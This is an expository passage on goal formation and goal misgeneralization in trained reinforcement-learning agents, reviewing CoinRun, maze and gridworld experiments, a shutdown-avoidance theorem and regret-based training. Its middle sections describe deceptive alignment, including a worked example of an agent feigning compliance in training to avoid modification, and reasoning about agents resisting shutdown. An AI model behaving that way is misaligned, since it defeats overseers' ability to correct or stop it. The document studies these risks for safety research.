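The agent initially assigns stones a value of 0. In deployment, it enters a level where touching a stone releases an apple. The value rises to 0.5 after the first stone, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and the agent begins to seek out stones. The engineers have switched off the real reward, but this makes no difference because the agent can still see its apple count. If stones then stop releasing apples, their value falls to 0.44 and then 0.22, and the agent stops seeking them out.

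In this example, collecting stones is a subgoal that the agent learned from experience. It could become a lasting objective, like that of the imagined stone-piling agent, only if the updates stopped after the value had risen or the stand-in itself changed. Here the weights determine the stand-in, so the agent always goes back to valuing whatever brings it apples.

Demski has suggested two possible reasons why a training algorithm would build another learning algorithm inside the network. The first is that if rewards are rare in training, a substitute for reward that responds to smaller signs of progress could give the network faster feedback. The second is that the training algorithm may learn too slowly, or adapt its pace poorly to the situation. Hubinger has proposed a simpler reason. The training algorithm can update the weights in response to an action only after the agent has taken it,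 so if the agent must learn something before it can act well, the network has to do that learning itself.

In the discussion that followed, one researcher objected that engineers can update the weights after every step, so training could in principle make any change that lasts from one step to the next. On this view, memory's advantage is that it can be easier to update. A recurrent network that counts payoffs can change its count to match new evidence, while training moves the weights only a little at a time.

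Of these reasons, only the rarity of rewards explains why a network would develop a substitute for reward. The others explain why it would adapt quickly, but an agent that observed its real reward could use that instead. The bandit agents described earlier observed their payoffs, so they needed no substitute. An inner learner that relied on observed reward would lose its signal if reward were switched off in deployment. The case that a trained policy could revise its values without reward therefore rests mostly on theory.

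Both learned optimisers and inner learners are easiest to describe if their objectives and abilities are separate parts. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* doubted that trained systems would divide so neatly, since humans don't seem to. People often seem to change their objectives, as when someone who wanted a family later decides to devote their life to public service instead. Ngo and colleagues likewise allow for policies with several goals that interact in complicated ways. If trained agents are like this, we cannot assume that a single objective stays constant when their behaviour changes, and it may be unclear whether a given change reflects a new goal or a shift in the balance between old ones.

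### Deceptive alignment

An agent could also seem to acquire a goal in deployment because it had concealed that goal during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It would occur if a learned optimiser had an objective different from the training objective, but behaved as training required in order to avoid being modified.

In their example, a robot moves around a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. It plays five episodes, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it avoids the update and can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A twice and then to B three times.

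A robot trained to go to A could have the same objective all along and still suddenly start going to B just after the updates stopped. To an observer, this would look like a new goal acquired without reward, but it belongs under sense 1 because the objective didn't change.

The robot doesn't even need to know which episode it is in. If it always went to B, it would get there once before being modified. If it tossed a coin in every episode, it would have a one-in-four chance of going to A in both training episodes, and would then reach B 1.5 times on average in the remaining three. Otherwise, it would reach B once. Tossing a coin would therefore get it to B an average of $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 1.125$ times, slightly more than always going to B.

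Hubinger and colleagues think deceptive alignment requires an agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. The agent must also know that training selects it by some standard, know something about that standard, and expect the threat of modification to end. It might learn some of this from its ordinary work. A system that forecasts technology stocks, for instance, might receive data about how companies train AI.

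They give arguments for and against this being likely, and call their analysis speculative. Many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data, and once an agent is cooperating for strategic reasons, training does little to correct its objective. On the other hand, watching for a chance to defect takes computation that the agent could have spent on its task.

Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, using a date to distinguish the two. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that training can fail to remove such a conditional policy. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers trained the models to have it deliberately.

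A goal that an agent concealed during training could be hard to distinguish from one it acquired in deployment. Clearing the agent's memory would remove an acquired goal, but it might also make a deceptive agent behave well again, if the agent had worked out from recent experience that training was over. A better test would be to reset the agent and give it evidence that training had ended, but none of the other experiences that might have taught it the goal. If it still pursued the goal, the goal was probably in its weights.

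### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to predict what an agent will do in a new situation without knowing which goal it learned. They represent a goal as a function $r$ that assigns a reward to every state. The training-compatible goal set, $G_T$, contains every such function under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal:

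$$G_T = \{\, r : \pi(s) \text{ maximises expected return under } r \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}} \,\},$$

where $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set of states that the agent visited in training. For the CoinRun agent, $G_T$ includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. The shutdown state gives its reward once. Some of the other states are recurrent, so the agent can keep returning to them and collecting their rewards. The proof swaps rewards between states.

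Suppose that a goal gives shutdown a reward of 10, and gives three rooms rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The agent can stay in any room indefinitely, but it discounts the future so heavily that staying is worth only twice the room's reward. The best room is therefore worth 6, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the rooms, that room becomes worth 20 and shutdown is worth at most 3, so the agent stays on. None of these states appeared in training, so both goals fit the training data equally well.

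In this example, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into three goals that favour avoiding it, and no two starting goals produce the same one. At least three-quarters of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, the proportion is at least $n/(n+1)$. More recurrent states qualify when the agent discounts the future less heavily, so the proportion can be higher.

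The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, and a discount factor high enough for at least one recurrent state to qualify. It also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar further assume that the agent learned a goal during training and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from $G_T$.

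Even if all this holds, the agent does not acquire a new final goal. It avoids shutdown as a means to a goal it already had, although that goal may include preferences about states it never encountered in training.

Alex Turner, who co-authored the earlier theorem on which the proof relies, objected strongly to the assumption that agents learn goals from $G_T$. Like Ringer, Turner regards reward as a signal that adjusts the weights, and sees no good reason to expect the resulting network to represent a reward function and maximise the discounted sum of that function's values. Turner thinks calling such functions "goals" encourages people to confuse the signal that shaped a network with what the network learned.

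Turner also argued that the assumption makes bad predictions. In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent tended to go to the top right and sometimes went to the cheese. $G_T$ places no limits on what an agent might value in new mazes, so it includes, for example, the goal of reaching the bottom-left square in those mazes. Most goals in $G_T$ would not produce the behaviour the researchers saw. Turner had predicted that behaviour by assuming the agent would learn motivations related to things that accompanied reward in training.

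Krakovna agreed that $G_T$ cannot generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but said it might still predict a tendency to seek power. Avoiding shutdown could also be useful for the motivations Turner described. Another defender of the theorem added that a policy can be optimal for some reward function without containing that function as a separate part. Turner replied that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour we have already seen, which is not the same as predicting behaviour.

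I find Turner's objection convincing against the random draw, and so against treating $n/(n+1)$ as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown. Training favours some of the compatible goals over others, and we can't tell which from the theorem. The swapping argument still shows why an agent that plans ahead might avoid shutdown under many goals, even if its training never involved an off switch.

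## Tests of game-playing agents in altered levels

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem counts the goals that fit an agent's training, but it can't show which of them a real agent learned. Researchers can narrow this down by training an agent in levels where two goals call for the same behaviour, freezing its weights, and then putting it in levels where the goals call for different behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments designed to show an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers altered games from Procgen, a set of simple arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Most agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

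All of these agents were feedforward networks that saw one frame of the game at a time and carried nothing over from one step to the next. They were therefore memoryless policies, which cannot acquire a lasting goal from their experience. The experiments show that such an agent can still give a strong impression of having acquired one.

### The coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places in the test levels, the agent dodged and jumped as competently as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

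The coin may still have influenced the agent slightly. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so the researchers estimated how often their agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

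Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Ignoring the coin in those levels would have lowered an agent's average reward by at most 0.2 points per episode (2% of 10), but this was enough to change what it learned.

It isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why with a simple bound. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

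$$\text{best average return} - \text{average return of the substitute policy} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the substitute policy. In their own grid games, also with feedforward agents, standard training needed about 10% of such levels in two games and about 1% in a third, so the 2% figure is specific to one version of CoinRun. Training methods that select the levels where an agent falls furthest short can reduce the share of such levels needed, but they also work by changing the weights.

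### Through the wall

The CoinRun agent could have been trying to reach the end of the level, to move right, or to reach the tall wall that had always stood beside the coin. To separate the last two possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

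Another part of the same network seemed to favour the wall. The researchers had used an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. During training, the algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

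The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared much of their network. One possible reason is that choosing actions and predicting reward require different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the two parts separate networks. They found that the actor's network mostly extracted information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's extracted information about future reward and how the game changes from step to step. In Procgen, separating the networks reduced the information about the current training level in the actor's network by 20% and increased it in the critic's by 35%. This makes the difference in CoinRun less surprising, although it doesn't explain why one part favoured the wall and the other moving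 right.

The critic does not choose actions, so after training its estimates have no effect on what the agent does. A researcher who looked for the agent's goal by examining only the critic would have found a clear preference for the wall and predicted the wrong behaviour. On the internal notion of a goal, a represented objective counts only if it causes the behaviour, so the critic's preference for the wall does not count.

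### Cheese, lines and gems

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it kept going there after they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region. Larger regions made agents more likely to find the cheese elsewhere in the maze, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because even in training, going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

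In the second experiment, the agent trained in mazes where the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so it could not rely on location. It was then tested with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so it had to choose between the target's old shape and colour. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

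"Find the yellow thing" and "find the diagonal line" earned the same reward in training, so it's hard to call either choice a mistake. Langosco and colleagues call the result misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Nothing in the rewards favoured colour, so the agent's preference for it must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the images.

An agent can also pursue different targets in different mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of the cheese-seeking networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the network went to the cheese in some and to the corner in others.

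The choice was partly predictable from the layout. A statistical model used three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the separating square to the cheese, both in a straight line and in steps. Its predictions of whether the agent would reach the cheese were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracted the agent even when walls made the route long.

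This agent could go to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in the next, but it had no memory of the first maze. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context, which here was the maze in front of it. A change of target is therefore weak evidence of a new goal unless the agent's surroundings have stayed the same.

### Surplus keys

The Keys and Chests game is a closer example of a subgoal becoming a goal. The agent collects keys in a maze, and each key opens one chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

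The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. The extra keys earned no reward, and collecting them delayed the final one, which would lower the agent's return if later rewards count for less. A planner that wanted keys only for opening chests would have stopped once it had enough. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured keys partly because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards, which made keys easier to learn to pursue.

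Some agents were also distracted by the pictures of the keys they were carrying, which the game shows in the top-right corner of the screen. They occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. No training level could have rewarded this, but the agents were more likely drawn to anything that looked like a key than pursuing a new goal that appeared during play.

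The inventory display is also a minor exception to the claim that these agents had no memory. Like the switch that the cart could set and read, it lets the agent's past actions affect what the agent sees later. But it shows only how many keys the agent holds, which is far too little information to describe a new objective.

### Agent or device

An agent that gets stuck in a corner fails differently from one that runs skilfully to the wrong place. To distinguish these failures formally, Langosco and colleagues adapted a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system observed and did. The first is that the system is an agent trying to maximise some reward function $R$, and the second is that it is a device that responds to its inputs by some fixed rule $d$, without being optimised for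 anything.

Since nobody knows in advance which reward function or rule is the right one, each explanation averages over many candidates:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each candidate. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

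Under this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In other words, it must appear to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward function rewarded reaching one particular square, and the agent explanation allowed for some wrong moves. The candidate devices chose each move based on the kind of cell just ahead. The table gives the results for four kinds of behaviour. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

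| Behaviour in the grid | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method gives the intended answers, but the researchers wrote these trajectories themselves. The second row, for example, consists of shortest paths to the old goal square, designed to resemble what the maze agents did. The experiment therefore shows that the definition can separate competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, but not that the CoinRun agent passes the test. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that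 sensible priors over objectives are hard to choose.

The CoinRun agent might not pass this test easily. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a system that moves along the walls of a grid. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path much better than the goal of not bumping into walls (20.1 against 45.6 on the same kind of scale as in the table). A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" might similarly explain much of what the CoinRun agent does. But a purely reactive system can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo was reactive, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more simply than a list of its weights does.

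Langosco and colleagues' version of the method assumes a single goal for the whole trajectory. They left out the part of the original method most relevant to goals acquired during play, in which Orseau and colleagues let a system switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Orseau and colleagues applied this to a path that headed for one coloured balloon and then turned towards another. The score was 30.3 for an agent that could switch goals, 64.5 for a device, and 92.1 for an agent with only one goal.

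If an agent adopted a new goal halfway through an episode, the single-goal version could therefore misclassify the agent as a device. The switching version would do better if the new goal was among its candidates, which in this experiment were only four balloons. But it would detect only that the target had changed, not whether the agent had learned a new goal or its training had prepared it to switch when it saw a particular thing.

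### Shields without monsters

In Monster Gridworld, the agent behaves very much as if its goal changes during play. Shah and colleagues started each episode with five monsters, five shields and five apples in a 14-by-14 grid. When a monster catches an agent that is carrying a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear.

At first, the agent trained on 25-step episodes uses its shields to destroy the monsters, so an observer would probably call collecting shields a subgoal. The agent keeps collecting them after the last monster is gone, so shields seem to have become a goal in themselves partway through the episode.

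But the agent may have had the same preference from the start, since its short training episodes barely distinguished between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. When the agent destroyed the monsters, it created a situation it had rarely met in training. This distribution shift happened during the episode, so the goal seemed to appear then too.

The results for agents trained on 100-step episodes support this explanation. In the same test, these agents picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

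Shah and colleagues say that the agent trained on short episodes "doesn't switch completely to collecting apples", which implies that it partly switched. They describe its goal as lying between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. The averages come from eight agents for each training length, after the researchers discarded the best and the worst of ten.

Unlike the Procgen agents, these agents may have had memory. Shah and colleagues adapted the network from their own version of CoinRun, which included a recurrent layer, and the only structural change they describe is a simpler component for processing images. We therefore can't rule out from the network's design alone that the agents acquired a goal during play. But they could see the whole grid at every step, so they didn't need memory to know whether any monsters were left. Researchers could test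 this directly by clearing an agent's memory and putting it in a grid that had no monsters from the beginning. If it went for shields immediately, it could not have picked up the preference during that episode.

### When the goal was fixed

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory, so the CoinRun agent's tendency to run past the coin must already have been in its weights when training ended. The test was the first time anybody could see this tendency, so it is a new goal only in sense 1.

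We still don't know exactly which goal the agent had. The permeable-wall test is evidence against "reach the wall", but "move right" and "get as far as possible from the start" both fit what the agent did next. Each further test can eliminate some candidates, but others will still fit all the results.

Memory alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The network in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun had memory, in the form of a recurrent layer, and it too ran past the coin. When the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the training levels, their agents learned to get it wherever it was. But the correct goal was the same in every CoinRun level, so training didn't encourage the network to use its memory to work out what to pursue. To find out whether memory can supply a goal, researchers need agents whose task changes from one episode to the next, such as the agent that followed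 a misleading partner around the coloured spheres.

### Built to fail

These experiments also provide little evidence of how often agents behave like this, because researchers mostly designed them to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin next to the wall and the cheese in the corner. One of the researchers on the paper by Shah and colleagues recalls, in a comment under a post about it titled *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that they had the mechanism for Monster Gridworld in mind from the beginning and had to adjust the game "quite a bit" to get clean results. At one stage, the agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish, but the misleading partner example needed no such adjustment.

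There is some reason to expect this failure outside such experiments. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for it. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and the intended goal must coincide in training with something that can later be separated from it. They think almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, but even then an agent may still learn the intended goal.

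An example that nobody set up on purpose comes from Pong, the video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents trained on the ordinary game can learn to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

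Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar weaknesses across 17 Atari games. They made about 30 changes, most of which should make the games easier or leave them about as hard. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent they tested scored significantly lower overall on the altered games, although one type still scored above expert humans on average. The 128 people who played an original game and then an altered version adapted far better than the agents did.

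Lower scores show that the agents had relied on features of the original games, but not that they had the wrong goals. The Pong agent could equally be described as trying to keep level with the opponent's paddle or as trying to hit the ball, using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Under the second description, it has the right goal but a bad source of information. Both descriptions predict that the agent will miss if the opponent stands still. Shah and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could still hit the ball in the altered game, perhaps after a little extra training, and its behaviour there fitted some other goal.

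To estimate more systematically how common the problem is, Shah and colleagues suggest taking many features that stay constant in training, varying each in tests, and counting how often an agent competently pursues a different goal. Brown and Young take a related approach with their maze agents, varying the training itself and trying to predict which goal will result.

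## How training history decides what agents pursue among unfamiliar objects

Most of the tests in altered levels put an agent in one or two kinds of new situation, too few to tell whether its choices follow a pattern. Brown and Young gave each of their maze agents hundreds of new choices, then tried to predict those choices from the agent's training.

### 276 choices

The training goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For the modelling described below, they added 190 agents whose training included distractors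 (objects that gave no reward), for a total of 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. None of the 108 agents had encountered these in training, although some of the other 190 had seen green distractors. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

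They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system best known for rating chess players. Every object gets a score $V$, and the predicted chance that the agent picks object A over object B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

If object A scores 200 points higher than object B, the agent has a 76% chance of picking A over B. If B also scores 200 points higher than C, the agent should pick A over C 91% of the time. The scoring treats reaching neither object as a competitor with a score of zero. Most objects scored below zero, which means the agents usually ignored them.

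To test whether an agent's preferences were coherent, the researchers fitted the agent's object scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases, averaged over all the agents. Training did not require coherent preferences, since an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A without losing any points.

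This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its other choices, not how well its training predicts them. It also doesn't show that the agent represents an objective, since a network that simply steers towards anything cross-like would make coherent choices too.

### Traces of earlier training

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agent trained only on the red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained only on the red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, crosses had the strongest effect on later preferences and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

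Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on the blue diamond and then on the red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on the red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. An agent that already heads for red things will find the red cross without learning its shape. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

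Shape is important to only some maze agents. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated that experiment in smaller mazes with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

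The agents' apparent preference for shape seems to come from how images store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. A green line looks much like the old goal to an agent that relies on the green channel. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary and could change with the seed. When the researchers retrained agents on a plain black background, the agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line.

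Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Brown and Young trained just one agent for each training history, so a result caused by an unusual seed could look like an effect of that history. This makes Brown and Young's averages over many histories more trustworthy than their individual cases.

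### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young's predictive model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model first gives every object a value,

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features (1 for its colour and its shape, 0 for everything else) and $w$ contains the ten numbers. The matrix $S$ controls how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is

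$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training on goal $g$ without distractors, the model adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \quad \text{where} \quad p = \frac{e^{v_g}}{1 + e^{v_g}} \quad \text{and} \quad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the goal. The second term, the entropy, keeps $p$ below 1 to reflect that real agents are imperfect. The adjustments settle when $v_g = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young estimated $\tau$ at 0.698, which gives the goal a final value of 1.43 and the agent an 81% chance of reaching it.

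Training on $g$ also changes the value of every other object $x$:

$$v_x^{\text{new}} = v_x + \frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right), \quad \text{where} \quad k(x,g) = \phi_x \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g.$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two objects are to the network. An object gains more value the more similar it is to the goal and the further the goal's own value has to rise. A second training stage starts from the values at the end of the first.

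The model predicts that an agent trained on the red cross will usually choose a green cross over a red circle. With the fitted parameters, the red cross starts at −1.38, so training raises its value by 2.82. Its similarity to itself is 12.57 and its similarity to the green cross is 8.42, so the green cross gains $2.82 \times 8.42/12.57 = 1.89$ and goes from −1.06 to 0.83. The red circle has a similarity to the red cross of only 3.55, so it goes from −2.11 to −1.31.

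Training the agent first on a red ring raises the red cross from −1.38 to −0.45. The second stage then has to add only 1.89 instead of 2.82, so other crosses gain less from it. The table gives predictions for three training histories, which are calculated from the published parameters, not measured.

| Training | Green cross | Red circle | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 64% | 8% | 28% |
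| Red ring, then red cross | 22% | 40% | 37% |
| Red cross, then red ring | 39% | 31% | 30% |

In the model, reversing the order of the same two stages reverses the agent's preference between two objects it has never seen. Brown and Young compare this to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts an effect called blocking. For example, an animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a sound later added to the light.

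The model predicts real agents fairly well. The researchers measured its error as the average divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. On agents not used to fit it, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 if all three outcomes were assumed equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that used both stages and ignored their order had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full model's. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, though it can matter a great deal for particular pairs of goals.

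When fitted to all the agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear-cut cases. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects.

### Preferences that only look new

The model can predict, from an agent's training goals, most of the choices that an observer might take as evidence of a new goal, such as passing red circles to reach green crosses.

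The model needs information beyond an agent's training history to set its 57 parameters. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices that agents made in the tests, including choices among green objects and circles. Without seeing how any agent responded to green, they could not have estimated how similar green objects were to the others. Once they had the parameters, they could predict another agent's preferences from its training history alone.

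Like the CoinRun agent, these agents see one image at a time and have no memory, so their preferences among unfamiliar objects are new goals only in sense 1.

### Training against the worst case

If training determines what a memoryless agent will pursue in new settings, a different training method might guarantee that it pursues the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this for an agent that could learn a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, instead of its true goal, such as reaching the cheese.

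A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. A fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing.

Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average return over the training levels. The earlier bound showed that a policy that pursues the proxy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows that at least one such policy will pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and lose more than $\beta C$ of the true return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 1%, $\beta$ is 90% and $C$ is 0.5, this policy averages at most 0.01 below the best in training but loses more than 0.45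 in deployment. Ordinary training could therefore end with this policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

The alternative is to train on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return. An adversary, usually another program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize that maximum regret. If a mouse ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, the adversary will keep picking levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

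The policy observes the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal in every level, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This bound holds however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training set.

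Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing levels where the agent scores badly. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can pick levels where the cheese is walled off, from which the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable in most conditions, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It is also weaker if the agent can't see the whole level, since some regret may then be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary may choose only levels where regret can't fall further. The agent then has no incentive to improve in the others.

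### How well regret training works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, and the third game was a version of Keys and Chests. One kind of adversary stored levels with high regret and replayed them. A stronger kind also edited those levels to make similar ones.

In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. When the stronger adversary could calculate regret exactly, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to 0.001%. The agents that failed were still competent, since they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese. In the dish game, with very few distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less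 to prevent the failure than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

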